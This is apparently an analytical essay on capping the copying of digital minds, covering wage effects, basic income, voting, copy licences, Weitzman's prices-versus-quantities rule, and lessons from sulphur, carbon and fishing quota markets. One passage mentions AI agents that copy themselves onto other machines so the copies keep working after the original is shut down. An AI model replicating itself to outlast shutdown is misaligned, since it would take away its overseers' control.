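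Under Lianos's rule, a poor country would receive money on balance only once its fertility was below 1.5. A high licence price might bring fertility down that far, since world fertility would have to drop by almost a third to meet the cap. In de la Croix and Gosseries's simulation, expensive licences turned poor countries into sellers. But without licences, women in the model's richest countries would have had about two children each, and women in many rich countries now have far fewer.

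## How limits on copying digital minds entered the discussion, 1994-2026

Low birth rates have removed much of the reason to cap human births, but a population of digital minds could grow far faster than any human one. Economists and philosophers began to discuss limits on its growth thirty years after Boulding's book, at first out of concern about wages.

### Why cheap copying lowers wages

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson asked what would happen if scientists learned to turn a human brain into software before they could design an equally capable AI from scratch. They would model how each small part of the brain responds to its neighbours, record how the parts connect, and run the model on a computer, without needing to understand how the brain thinks. Hanson called the result an upload. It would act as the original person did, and many people would believe it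 had feelings.

People take about two decades to raise and train, but a copy of an upload could start work immediately with all the original's skills. The number of uploads could therefore grow as fast as factories could build computers to run them, if somebody paid.

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether more minds like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy would start with none of these. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough for its life to be worth living. If lawyers earn much more than that, she might agree even if the copy had to borrow the money for its computer and repay it from its wages.

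Each copy then has the same reason to agree to be copied. As more lawyers compete for work, the wage falls towards the lowest income at which any such lawyer would agree to a copy. Most lawyers might refuse, but a few willing ones could supply the whole market. There would be more lawyers than before, but many of the original ones would have lost their jobs, and a large share of those still working would be copies of one person.

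In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said a digital copy's wage has to cover the computer, the copy's share of the cost of training, and enough extra to get two capable minds to compete for the same kind of job. Suppose human lawyers earn $100,000 a year, a computer that can run a digital lawyer costs $1,000 a year, and training the first digital lawyer costs $500,000. Spread over 10,000 copies, the training adds a one-time cost of $50 each. At first, every copy brings in about $99,000 a year more than it costs. Competition then pushes the wage down to a little above $1,000 a year, which no human lawyer could live on.

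Hanson did not expect reluctance to copy oneself to limit the number of uploads for long. The uploads most willing to live on little would make the most copies, and the copies would share their outlook. Lenders would also look for such uploads, because they would be the most likely to repay. He did not expect reckless copying to dominate either, since uploads who made copies that could not support themselves would eventually run out of money.

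He developed the scenario in *The Age of Em* (2016), where he calls uploads "ems". The book predicts, in a passage quoted in Bryan Caplan's Econlib review, that wages will fall "to near the full cost of the computer hardware". Ability would no longer earn much extra pay, because employers could copy the most able minds as easily as any others. They would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than today, since lawyers would no longer cost more than janitors.

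The prediction assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they do not organise to avoid competing with one another. Hanson had noted in 1994 that a family of copies might decide centrally how many copies to make, to control prices. Such a family would in effect set its own cap and keep the extra income, but only until another family learned the same job and offered to work for less. A lasting limit would therefore probably require a law.

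The argument also ties wages to the cost of hardware without showing that hardware will be cheap. If chips or electricity ran short, the lawyer's computer might cost $50,000 a year. The wage would then stay above $50,000, but most of it would go to the computer's owner.

Caplan, who rejects limits on human births, thinks population growth has not driven human wages down to subsistence for centuries, but he accepts that it would once people could copy minds like software. He criticises Hanson for neglecting the welfare of biological humans. However, Hanson argued in 1994 that total wealth would rise, so people who owned a broad mix of assets, including shares in firms that lent to uploads, could stop working and still grow richer. That would not help people who own only their ability to work.

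### Whether a government could limit the number of copies

Hanson expected voters to demand a ban on copying, or at least severe restrictions. He thought that without a world government or strong treaties, a ban would only delay uploads until another country developed them. Even with a world government, people might copy in secret. If politicians had to act, he wanted them to tax uploads and copies and give the money to those who would otherwise lose out. He admitted in a footnote that if each copy is counted separately, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

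A tax on copies would leave the total to private decisions, like the financial incentives that Enke and Cain preferred to a cap on births. If the gain from a copy is $99,000 a year, a $10,000 tax would not stop anyone from making one at first, but it would keep the wage from falling below about $11,000.

In a 2004 book, the bioethicist James Hughes called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". The two debated it by email in 2006. Hughes favoured controls on upload reproduction and argued that only existing people have rights, so a limit would not violate the rights of copies that nobody had made. Hanson replied that keeping wages far above the cost of making uploads would "prevent the vast majority of uploads from existing at all", and would require population controls far more severe than China's.

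Hanson counted the uploads that a cap would prevent as a loss, because he thought it good to create someone whose life is worth living, even if that person is poor, though he added that this need not decide the matter. If he is right about their value, a cap on copies causes a very large loss that wage figures don't include. A cap harms only existing people and digital minds who would have gained from more copies if Hughes is right.

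Hughes also proposed laws that would indirectly limit the number of copies, such as a minimum wage and a rule that each upload must spend at least 30 per cent of its processing time on its own enrichment. He accepted that these laws would reduce the incentive to make copies, just as compulsory schooling had reduced the incentive to have children for their labour. With a minimum wage of $10,000 in the example, employers would make only copies whose work was worth at least that much. A cap set at the same number of copies would leave the same gap of about $9,000 between the value of a copy's work and the cost of running it, and the price of a copy licence would come out of that gap.

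The further a limit on copying raised upload wages above their unregulated level, the more anyone could gain by making copies in secret. Hanson therefore doubted that regulation could raise wages to more than ten times that level, say from $1 a year to $10. He gave no evidence for the factor of ten. Even if it is right, an upload that could live on $1 a year might live very well on $10, so a limit could greatly help the copies that existed even though their wages would still be tiny by human standards.

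He told io9 that competition between places would also undermine strict rules. If most governments were cautious about the first ems, the few that welcomed them would grow so fast that they would soon dominate the world. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a forum post, lists two ways this might not happen. A world government or a superpower could impose one population policy everywhere. Or defensive weapons could become so strong that a country, or even a single community, could limit its population and still hold off larger neighbours.

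Hanson did not rule out legal limits. An extract from *Rules*, the chapter on law in *The Age of Em*, mentions "the wide range of legal environments" that might cover copying. He told Hughes that economists usually analyse a lightly regulated case first, without recommending it, because it is the simplest. In the book, he assumes that governments and other institutions will mostly fail to prevent outcomes that many people would regret. A reader who doubts this assumption can still accept the wage argument, which is about what would happen if nobody limited copying.

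### How copying would strain a basic income and elections

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) moved the discussion from wages to public institutions. If machines put many people out of work, a government might pay everyone a basic income from taxes. Digital minds whose interests mattered as much as ours would seem to have an equal claim to it. Shulman and Bostrom argue that rapid copying could then exhaust the money.

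For example, a country of one million people with $10 billion a year for a basic income can pay each person $10,000. It also has 1,000 digital minds with the same entitlement, and their number doubles every month, the pace Hanson thought an em economy might reach. After ten months there are 1,024,000 digital minds, and an equal share of the budget is about $4,900 a year. After twenty months there are more than a billion, and a share is less than $10.

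A digital mind might live on that, but a human could not. Dividing the money by need would not keep the humans alive either. In one illustration by Shulman and Bostrom, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. A government that spent its money where it did the most good would then spend nearly all of it on digital minds.

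If every mind had one vote, the digital minds in the example would gain a majority of the votes in the tenth month and could then rewrite the rules for the basic income and for property.

The example uses a fixed budget, but copies that work would add to what a government can tax. The scheme runs out of money only if each new mind receives more than it adds in tax revenue. Hanson's wage argument makes this likely if the scheme is funded by taxing wages, because a mind that earns just enough to pay for its computer has almost nothing left to tax. A tax on the owners of computers and other capital might raise far more.

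Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could make the world astronomically rich. They compare giving humans all resources with giving them 0.01 per cent and leaving the rest to digital minds that benefit from resources far more efficiently. The second option might be more than 90 per cent as good for humans as the first, because there would be so much more to divide. They think it would be harder to ensure that such a division lasted once humans were heavily outnumbered.

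They conclude that protecting a basic income for humans would require favouring humans over digital minds that have at least equal status and greater need, limiting how fast digital minds reproduce, or doing some of both. Either would be hard to reconcile with principles that most people accept for humans, including reproductive liberty.

### The garden-debris case

Shulman and Bostrom decide which restrictions are fair by asking whether we would accept them for humans with the same abilities. They rely on two principles of non-discrimination, which hold that two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence.

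Shulman and Bostrom then imagine that people could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. If even a few people did this without being able to support the children, they would soon bankrupt any welfare system. Societies would probably limit how fast people could reproduce, perhaps by requiring would-be parents to post a bond large enough to meet the children's needs, or by issuing reproductive permits "allocated on a quota basis". If such rules would be acceptable for humans, Shulman and Bostrom argue, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds that can reproduce as quickly.

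Even if societies would restrict the reactor, as predicted, they could be wrong to do so. Governments have limited births in ways that few people would now defend, including forced sterilisation. The restriction has to be justified by the reason for it, which here is that unlimited reproduction would leave everyone without support, including the children.

A reactor that makes babies is a better comparison for copying digital minds than ordinary parenthood is, because it removes pregnancy. Many objections to birth limits concern what a state might do to a woman's body, and these don't apply to a reactor or to a computer that copies minds. People would still have an interest in raising children, so a society with reactors would presumably let them have some. By the same reasoning, a digital mind that wanted a companion like itself would have some claim to make one. The comparison therefore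 supports limiting copying but not banning it completely.

It also supports a rule based on how fast someone reproduces rather than on what they are made of. A digital mind that made one copy every 25 years would threaten the welfare system no more than a human parent would, and the two principles give no reason to treat it more strictly.

Companies and governments would make many of the copies, usually because they wanted workers rather than children. A company that makes 10,000 copies of a lawyer cannot object that a limit stops it from raising a family, so restricting it should need less justification than restricting people with reactors.

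The comparison is weaker on costs. A baby needs years of care before it can earn anything, while a copied lawyer could support itself from the first day. Ten thousand extra lawyers might never ask for public money, but they would immediately lower other lawyers' wages. Governments do not normally stop people from having children to protect existing workers from competition. The garden-debris case therefore supports a limit well when copies would depend on public funds. A limit meant to keep wages up needs a further argument, perhaps that wages would fall too far and too fast for people to adjust.

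Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. If all the copies were one person, they might have to share one basic income, and copying would not drain the budget. Hanson thought in 2006 that in most cases copies would soon become different enough to count separately. That seems right for copies that lead different lives, but it is less clear for one that runs for an hour to finish a task.

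### What a bond and a quota would each do

A bond would protect public money without fixing the number of copies. If a digital mind costs $1,000 a year to run and savings earn 5 per cent, a bond of $20,000 would support it indefinitely. Someone with $2 million could make 100 copies, and taxpayers would owe them nothing. But the required bond would shrink as computers became cheaper. At Hanson's illustrative cost of $1 a year, it would be only $20, and the same $2 million would cover 100,000 copies.

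This would keep the welfare budget from running out, but it would do little to protect wages and nothing to stop a rich person from buying an election by making copies that could vote. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with their copies, so that the number of copies would not affect the result.

A quota fixes the number of copies whatever they cost, as Boulding's certificates would fix the number of births. It makes most sense when the harm depends on the total number of copies, for instance if every copy draws on a limited supply of electricity. Shulman and Bostrom mention permits only briefly, without saying how many there should be, who would receive them, or whether holders could sell them. To become a tradable copy licence, their suggestion would need a market like the one Boulding added to a ration of births.

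### Regulating the reproduction of AI systems

Bostrom and Shulman return to the subject in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a list of tentative claims. They state more directly that governments would have to regulate how AI systems reproduce. They add that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or control the production of such minds. A universal safety net would also require limits on AI reproduction in the short run, whereas for humans the problem would arise only in the very long run.

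They also argue for regulation on behalf of the copies themselves. Human parents usually care about their children, but a firm or state that creates digital minds may not care about them at all. Regulation therefore has to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough, either because others would treat them badly or because of how they are built.

A cap alone would not ensure that copies are treated well. A company with licences for 1,000 copies could legally make 1,000 miserable ones, and trade might direct the licences to whoever could extract the most work from each copy. The regulator would have to attach conditions to each licence, such as a minimum standard of treatment. Boulding's scheme had no such conditions, although Suppes thought a state might assess couples who wanted extra children.

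Bostrom and Shulman also say that equal moral status does not require identical laws, and that digital minds may need different rules on reproduction from otherwise equivalent biological minds because they are easier to copy. This is compatible with the garden-debris case as long as the rules differ in line with the difference in speed. Bostrom and Shulman compare such limits to campaign finance laws, which may restrict the political speech of billionaires because their money gives them much more influence than other people have.

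### Work on AI populations and copying in 2025 and 2026

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, gives a reason to expect many digital minds soon after the first. Training an AI system is expensive compared with running it, so whoever pays for the training will probably run thousands to millions of copies fairly quickly. If digital minds could replicate themselves, their number might grow even faster.

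The forecasts also list things that might slow this growth. Developers might restrain themselves, and money for more computers might run short. Governments might ban digital minds, require monitoring, or set "rate limits" on their production. Under a rate limit, unlike a cap on the number in existence, the total can keep growing. If a government allowed 1,000 new copies a year and nobody deleted any, there would be 10,000 after ten years and 100,000 after a hundred. A human population at replacement fertility eventually stops growing because everyone dies, but digital minds need not die.

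A related limit appears in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal framework for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. One danger it addresses is an agent that copies itself onto other machines, where the copies keep working after someone has shut down the original or withdrawn its authority. The framework covers whether an agent may replicate and to what "descendant depth", the number of generations of copies that may follow it. A limit on depth alone would not cap the total number of copies. If each agent could make 100 copies, a two-generation limit would still allow one agent to have 10,100 descendants.

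Losing control of copies is a danger whether or not the copies have interests. AI companies already run many thousands of agents at once, but nobody knows whether any of them matters morally. Bostrom and Shulman report considerable disagreement about what makes a system conscious and what gives it moral status. They add that, on many popular views, some existing AI systems could have both to some degree. For now, a government could more easily justify a limit on agents by the agents' effects on people than by what it owes the agents.

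*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that almost nobody has tried to work out what legal protections for digital people would look like. It sees a case for letting them own property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them, and for forbidding anyone to restart a saved copy that had objected to being restarted. But it warns that some rights could make it easier for digital people to take power, and calls for research into which rights would be desirable. In a licence market, a digital mind without property rights could not hold a licence for its own copies.

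As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a detailed design for tradable copy licences, though one may exist in the scattered writing on digital minds. Proposals for bonds, quotas and rate limits leave open what a licence would permit, how long it would last and what its price would measure.

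## Efficiency: what a market in copy licences would price

The simplest copy licence would follow Boulding's rule and give every new mind the right to create a fixed number of others. That rule would not limit the number of digital minds.

### Why Boulding's rule fails for copies

Suppose there are 1,000 digital minds, each with a licence to make one copy. Copying takes an hour, and nobody deletes anyone. In the first hour, the 1,000 minds make 1,000 copies and use up their licences. Each copy also receives a licence, so in the second hour the copies make another 1,000. After a year (8,760 hours), there are about 8.76 million minds, although none of them has made more than one copy.

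If each digital mind instead receives eleven units, as in Boulding's variant for both sexes, and each generation uses all its units within an hour, the 1,000 minds make 1,100 copies, those make 1,210, and so on. After 100 hours there are over 150 million minds. A hundred human generations would take about 3,000 years, and nearly everyone born in that time would be dead by the end.

Digital minds need not die, so a regulator who cares about their number must limit how many run at once. A copy licence therefore has to cover running one copy for a fixed period, such as a year, and a new copy must not come with a new licence. In this respect, it would be closer to the Acid Rain Program's yearly licences than to Boulding's certificate.

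### A cap of six million copies

The numbers in this example are invented. Copies compete for work, as in Hanson's wage argument, so each earns $100,000 a year minus one cent for every copy running. Each copy's hardware costs $1,000 a year. If anyone may copy freely, companies add copies until the wage falls to $1,000, at 9.9 million copies.

Now the government caps the number at 6 million, and the wage settles at $40,000. A company that runs one more copy gains $40,000 and pays $1,000 for hardware, so it will bid up to $39,000 a year for a licence, and competition pushes the price to that level. The whole $39,000 is scarcity rent, since the price would be zero if the government issued 9.9 million licences. The rent on 6 million licences comes to $234 billion a year, and the initial allocation determines who collects it.

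| Copies running | Wage | Licence price | Total scarcity rent | Value of work forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 million (no cap) | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 8 million | $20,000 | $19,000 | $152 billion | $18 billion |
| 6 million | $40,000 | $39,000 | $234 billion | $76 billion |
| 4 million | $60,000 | $59,000 | $236 billion | $174 billion |

The last column shows the cost of the cap. A limit of 6 million prevents 3.9 million copies from being made. If wages reflect what one more copy produces, the most valuable of these would have produced $39,000 a year more than its hardware cost, and the least valuable would have only covered its hardware cost. The average loss is $19,500 per copy, or $76 billion a year in total. The cap is therefore worthwhile only if the missing copies would have done more than $76 billion of harm a year. This calculation excludes any value the copies' lives would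 have had to the copies themselves, which Hanson would count as a further loss.

A cap can pass this test and still be too strict. If every copy does $25,000 of harm a year, a cap of 6 million prevents $97.5 billion of harm and leaves society $21.5 billion better off. A cap of 7.4 million would leave it about $31 billion better off, because the additional 1.4 million copies are worth more than the harm they do. In general, the best cap makes the licence price equal to the harm from one more copy.

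The market price of $39,000 measures only one side of that comparison, which is what a company would gain from another copy. It doesn't measure the harm the copy would do to everyone else. If the government halved the cap to 3 million, the price would rise to $69,000, even though the copies would be no more harmful than before.

Lower wages are not an externality that makes the market inefficient, because employers gain what workers lose. When 6 million copies are running, one more lowers the wage of each of the others by a cent, or $60,000 a year in total. That is more than the new copy earns, but employers save the same amount. The government may have good reasons to prevent this transfer from workers to employers, but they are reasons of fairness. To justify the $76 billion on efficiency grounds, there has to be some other benefit, such as less strain on the electricity supply or fewer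 copies that depend on public money.

### Speed and deletion

If each licence cost $39,000, companies would look for ways to get more work from it. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware. They cite Hanson's estimate that doubling a mind's speed would come close to doubling the cost of running it, up to speeds well above human. If so, a company could double a copy's speed for about $1,000 a year instead of buying a second licence.

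If every company did this, the 6 million copies would run at 1.65 times the normal speed and do the work of 9.9 million. The work of one more copy would again be worth only $1,000, and the licence price would fall to zero. The cap would still limit the number of minds, which might be enough to protect an election, but it would not limit electricity use or the effect on wages. To limit those, each licence would have to cover a year of running at a standard speed, so a copy running at double speed would need two licences a year.

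The cap would also give companies a reason to delete minds. Shulman and Bostrom expect that economic pressure will often lead companies to erase obsolete minds even without a cap, since a copy of the newest edition can immediately take over the hardware. Without a cap, a company gains by keeping an older copy if the copy's work is worth more than the $1,000 its hardware costs. With a cap of 6 million, the work must be worth more than $40,000, because the company could sell the licence or use it for a newer mind.

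Shulman and Bostrom argue that dying young may be an especially serious loss for a mind that could have lived for a very long time. A regulator could tie each licence to a particular copy for a minimum number of years. Companies would pay less for such licences, and copies would produce less value, but fewer would have very short lives.

### Companies instead of parents

One objection to a market in birth licences is that a rich household can outbid a poor one that wants a child more, because money matters less to the rich. The objection does not apply to buyers who want a profit, as most buyers of copy licences would. Two companies that each expect to make $39,000 from another copy will bid the same amount, whatever their size, as long as both can borrow. Company bids are therefore a better measure of what copies would produce than parents' bids are of how much they want children. A digital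 mind that wanted a companion would still face the poor household's problem, because it would have to use its own savings to bid against companies.

The case for letting people trade licences is weaker for copies than for births. A woman who wants no children can benefit from her birth licence only by selling it or giving it away, but a company with a copy licence and no work of its own can run a copy and hire it out. If copies can work for anyone over a network, a ban on selling licences might hardly change what work they do. Trade would still help if one company paid $5,000 a year for the hardware to run a copy and another paid $1,000, but the first company could also rent hardware from the second.

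Few people want more than a handful of children, but one company might buy all 6 million copy licences. Each copy it hired out would lower the wage of all its other copies, so it would make the most money by running 4.95 million copies at a wage of $50,500 and leaving 1.05 million licences unused. The unused licences would cost society another $46 billion a year in lost work.

A proposed market for immigration raises similar problems. *Tradable Immigration Quotas* (Fernández-Huertas Moraga and Rapoport, 2013) cites experiments in which a continuous exchange produced competitive prices even with only a few large traders. In other experiments, a single dominant buyer or seller moved the price but did little damage to efficiency. These results are only partly reassuring for copy licences, because the company in the example causes harm by withholding copies from the labour market, and a well-designed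 licence exchange would not stop that. A limit on how many licences one company may hold would be more useful.

### Copies that do unequal harm

Until now every copy has been alike, so it has not mattered which 6 million run. Suppose instead that copies differ and two companies want the last licence. One would use it for an accountant that brings in $45,000 a year after hardware costs and does $10,000 of harm. The other would use it for a computer security tester that brings in $50,000 but does $60,000 of harm, because it sometimes breaks into systems it was not supposed to touch. The second company outbids the first, and society loses $10,000 a year when it could have gained $35,000.

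Fernández-Huertas Moraga and Rapoport faced a related problem because immigrants differ too. In their scheme, rich countries agree on how many immigrants to admit in total, each country receives a quota, and countries can pay others to admit more. As in a pollution market, trade lets the countries with the lowest costs do more.

They then let countries choose among types of immigrant. In one example, two countries must admit 100 people of two types. The total cost is 2,625 if each country has to take equal numbers of both types, and 2,400 if each can choose its own mix. Choice helps because the country that chooses also bears the cost. But a company that chooses which minds to copy passes much of the harm on to other people, so free choice may make the result worse.

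Pollution economists have suggested trading ratios to deal with unequal harm. A plant whose smoke does twice as much damage per ton must hand in twice as many licences for each ton. If the security copy needed six licences, its company could bid no more than about $8,300 for each, and the accountant's company would win. Hagen (2022), in *Tradable immigration quotas revisited*, adapts these ratios to immigration but doubts that they are practical, since the planner would have to know every country's costs and benefits precisely. A regulator of copies would need to know how much harm each kind of copy does, which may be even harder to find out, and companies would have a strong incentive to pass off harmful copies as less harmful kinds, such as accountants.

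Hagen also identifies a problem that could affect trade in copy licences between countries. In his model, every rich country benefits when any of them takes in poor people, but some value this more than others. Suppose two countries with identical costs must admit six groups of immigrants between them. The total cost is lowest if each admits three, but a country that cares more about the total might admit four, leaving two for the other, because it mistakenly believes this raises the total. Likewise, a country that feared a large digital population might run inefficiently few copies and sell its remaining licences, which other countries would then use. Hagen shows that the market becomes efficient again if every country understands that its own trades cannot change the total.

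A simpler response to unequal harm is to run a separate market for each type of copy, an option that Fernández-Huertas Moraga and Rapoport mention for immigrants. A regulator could set one cap for copies that work on other people's computer systems and another for all other copies. It would still have to classify copies, but it would not need to set an exchange rate between the harm from a security breach and the harm from a strained power grid.

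Theory gives some support for restricting trade in such cases. Williams, in *Prices vs Quantities vs Tradable Quantities*, finds that when regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, fixed quantities can be more efficient than tradable ones, even when trading ratios reflect the expected benefits. If the benefits of limiting each good are independent, tradable quantities are never the best choice. The benefits of preventing security breaches and power shortages may be close to independent, because running fewer digital accountants does nothing to prevent a breach.

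Also unlike pollution, immigrants care where they go. Fernández-Huertas Moraga and Rapoport would let them rank countries and would pay each country only for the people it received, which gives unpopular countries a reason to become more attractive. If digital minds could refuse an employer, a company that treated them badly might be unable to use its licences. But a country needs many willing immigrants, while a company could use all its licences on copies of one willing mind. In his exchange with Hughes, Hanson noted that a limit on the total would not stop this kind of selection. A government would also have to limit the number of copies of each mind.

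### Licence, tax or bond

If the government knew exactly what copies were worth, a tax of $39,000 a year per copy would lead companies to stop at 6 million, just as the cap does. If it is unsure, it can fix the number of copies with licences or the price with a tax, but not both. A bond fixes neither. If a company could borrow the money for a $20,000 bond at 6 per cent and earn 5 per cent on it, posting the bond would cost only $200 a year, and companies would still run 9.88 million copies. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) derives a rule for regulation in general that a government could use to choose between licences and a tax. Under this rule, it should use licences if, as copies multiply, the harm from one more copy rises faster than the value of one more copy falls, and a tax otherwise.

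Suppose copies turn out to be worth $10,000 a year more than the government expected. Under the cap, companies still run 6 million, and the licence price rises to $49,000. Under the tax, they run 7 million. If each copy does $39,000 of harm however many there are, 7 million is the right number, and the cap costs society $5 billion a year.

The result changes if harm rises steeply with the number of copies, perhaps because the power grid is close to its limit. Suppose one more copy does $39,000 of harm when there are 6 million, and each copy after that does four cents more harm than the one before. The best number is then 6.2 million. The cap misses this slightly, which costs $1 billion a year, while the tax allows 800,000 copies too many, which costs $16 billion.

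Weitzman's formula gives the advantage of a price over a fixed quantity as

Δ = σ²(C″ + B″) / (2C″²).

For copies, C″ is the amount by which each copy lowers the value of the next, one cent in the example. B″ is minus the amount by which each copy raises the harm from the next. σ² is the average squared error in the government's estimate of a copy's value, here the square of $10,000. The formula gives the tax an advantage of $5 billion if every copy does the same harm, and the cap an advantage of $15 billion if each copy raises the harm from the next by four cents.

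Weitzman compared prices with quotas that a planner sets for each producer. He found that prices do better when many producers have different costs, because a price leads those with the lowest costs to do more. Tradable licences have much the same advantage. The main question for copies is therefore how much damage a wrong total would do. Fernández-Huertas Moraga and Rapoport prefer quotas to taxes because a quota guarantees the agreed number, but by Weitzman's rule that guarantee matters only if missing the number would do a lot of damage.

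Getting the quantity wrong does serious harm near a threshold. Weitzman's example is the level of pollution at which a river becomes unfit for swimming. For copies, the threshold might be the point at which the power grid fails or, if copies can vote, the point at which they form a majority. Nobody has measured how the harm from digital minds would rise with their number, so Weitzman's rule does not yet give a general reason to prefer a tax or a cap.

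Weitzman shows that the case for a cap is stronger when the government's errors about value and harm tend to go in the same direction. The basic formula assumes that these errors are unrelated, but an advance in AI that made copies better at their jobs might also make them better at breaking into computers. If the value and harm of each copy are both $10,000 higher than the government expected, and the harm per copy doesn't depend on the number of copies, 6 million is still the right number. The old tax would let companies run 7 million.

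Separate governments might choose badly even if each followed the rule. Weitzman (2019) finds in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* that each jurisdiction does best by applying the rule to its own costs and benefits. If a country's copies mostly harm people abroad, the harm at home may rise slowly even when the harm to the world rises steeply. That country would choose a tax when a cap would be better for everyone.

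### What happened to sulphur and carbon prices

Annual sulphur dioxide emissions from American power plants fell from about 16 million tons in 1990 to about 5 million in 2010, well below the final cap of 8.95 million. Later regulations caused part of that fall. Schmalensee and Stavins, in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, conclude that the market performed well, but that much of its low cost was an unexpected result of earlier railway deregulation. Cheaper rail transport let many plants buy low-sulphur coal from the western states instead of installing expensive equipment, and the market left them free to do so.

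The price of a licence rose above $1,000 a ton in late 2005, as companies prepared for tighter limits, and fell below $1 by 2012. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute the collapse to court decisions and the regulations that followed. In 2008 a federal court objected that trade across a whole region did not guarantee that each state would stop polluting the states downwind. The EPA then wrote new rules that restricted trade between states, and the old licences became almost worthless. The market collapsed partly because it treated every ton alike, even though the harm from a ton depended on where it was emitted. Copy licences would face a similar risk if a court later decided that some copies were much more dangerous than others.

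In April 2006, licences in the European Union's carbon market cost about €30 a tonne. Then the first emissions reports showed that governments had issued more licences than companies needed, and the price roughly halved within days. Companies could not save these early licences for the next trading period, so by late 2007 the licences were worth almost nothing.

From 2008 companies could save unused licences, and they built up a surplus when the recession reduced industrial output. By 2013 the surplus covered about 2 billion tonnes of emissions, roughly a year's worth, and the price had fallen from nearly €30 to below €5. The EU postponed the sale of 900 million licences, and in 2019 it began to withdraw licences automatically whenever the surplus was large. The price reached about €100 in early 2023.

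A low price may only mean that demand is below the cap, as with births today, so it is not in itself a failure. But letting companies save unused licences is dangerous. If copies became less useful and the wage were $50,000 minus one cent for each copy running, companies would run only 4.9 million and leave 1.1 million licences unused. After three such years they would have saved 3.3 million, and if demand recovered they could run 9.3 million copies at once. Delaying the emission of a tonne of carbon dioxide by a few years makes little difference, because the gas stays in the atmosphere so long. But a power grid has to support all the copies running at the same time, so copy licences should expire at the end of each year.

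Without saving, however, a sudden rise in demand would have its full effect on the licence price. If the wage became $200,000 minus one cent for each copy, the licence price would jump to $139,000, and the cap would prevent $966 billion of work a year. The government could keep the price from rising above $60,000 by promising to sell extra licences at that price. But companies would then buy another 7.9 million licences, more than doubling the number of copies.

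## Equity: who receives copy licences and who gains

Under the cap of 6 million copies, employers pay $40,000 a year for work that would otherwise cost $1,000. The difference, $39,000 on each licence and $234 billion in all, could go to the public, to companies, to the state or to the copies themselves.

### Four ways to allocate the licences

Suppose the country has 300 million people. The government could give each of them a fiftieth of a licence every year, and a company that wanted to run one copy would buy fifty people's shares. Each person would receive $780 a year.

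Under grandfathering, companies would receive licences in proportion to the copies they ran before the cap. There were 9.9 million copies then, so a company that ran 1 million would get about 606,000 licences, worth $23.6 billion a year, although it made nothing from those copies before the cap.

The government could instead auction the licences and collect the $234 billion. De la Croix and Gosseries note that the effect of an auction on inequality depends largely on how the regulator spends the proceeds. If the government divided the money equally among everyone, each person would again receive $780. If it cut taxes on company profits, shareholders would gain most.

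Finally, the government could give the licences to the copies themselves, with a limit of one per copy. But with 9.9 million copies running, 3.9 million would get no licence, and somebody would have to switch them off. A gentler rule would give every copy about six-tenths of a licence, enough to run for about seven months of the year.

The last column of the table shows what a copy that works a full year has left after paying for a licence, if the law lets it keep its wages. The copy still has to pay $1,000 for hardware out of this amount.

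| Allocation | Each person | Company that ran 1 million copies | Treasury | Each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares to humans | $780 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Grandfathering | $0 | $23.6 billion | $0 | $1,000 |
| Auction | $0 | $0 | $234 billion | $1,000 |
| One licence to each copy | $0 | $0 | $0 | $40,000 |

Employers pay $234 billion more for the copies they still hire, and they lose another $76 billion because they can't hire the rest. If they pass all this on in higher prices, the average person pays about $1,030 more a year and gets $780 back under equal shares, leaving aside any harm that the cap prevents. Someone who buys less than three-quarters as much as the average person gains overall. Since poorer people buy less, equal shares would probably reduce inequality. Under grandfathering, a poor person would pay the higher prices and receive nothing.

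Human workers who compete with copies gain however the licences are allocated. A human lawyer who does the same work as a copy earns $40,000 instead of $1,000, and she doesn't need a licence.

Grandfathering also rewards companies that anticipate the cap. Each extra copy in the year that sets the allocation would give a company about six-tenths of a licence, worth almost $24,000 in every later year. Using an earlier year, as de la Croix and Gosseries do for births, would prevent this, but any company founded after that year would have to buy all its licences.

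### Fishing quotas in Iceland

Iceland grandfathered its fishing rights. According to ICSF (2021), an organisation that supports fishworkers, the government gave vessels quotas for cod and other bottom-living fish from 1984 to 1990, based on their catches in 1980–83. Owners could not divide a vessel's quota, and local councils and unions had to approve transfers that reduced a municipality's total, so sales were fairly rare.

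In 1991 Iceland introduced transferable fishing quotas for all species. The ten largest companies then held 24 per cent of the total quota, measured in cod equivalent. The ten largest now hold 57.7 per cent and the twenty largest 76.8 per cent, according to Matís' *Cross-ownership in the Icelandic seafood industry* (2026). The number of vessel operators with quotas fell from 1,174 in 1993 to 762 in 2007, according to the Ministry of Fisheries and Agriculture's *Icelandic Fisheries in Figures* (2008). Icelandic Times' *Four Hundred Thousand Million* counts 377 companies for the 2025–26 fishing year, though it may not count owners in the same way.

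If ten companies held 57.7 per cent of the copy licences, they would collect $135 billion a year.

Some of this concentration may have made fishing cheaper, because larger companies can afford better vessels and processing equipment. But *Insights into the performance of Iceland´s ITQ system* (Byrne, 2021) finds that the largest holders spread their quotas for several species over many vessels, so a company may not need such large holdings to run efficient vessels. For some species, concentration has reached levels that competition authorities associate with market power.

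Icelandic law limits each company to 12 per cent of the main quota. In the Directorate of Fisheries' *Combined catch share* (2023), the largest holder, Brim, had 11.34 per cent, but the figures did not yet combine the holdings of related companies. Matís describes a loophole that lets a company own just under half of another without the second company's quota counting towards its limit. A 2025 draft bill would lower this ownership threshold to 20 per cent, but it has not advanced. A limit on copy licences would have the same weakness unless the regulator also tracked who owned the companies.

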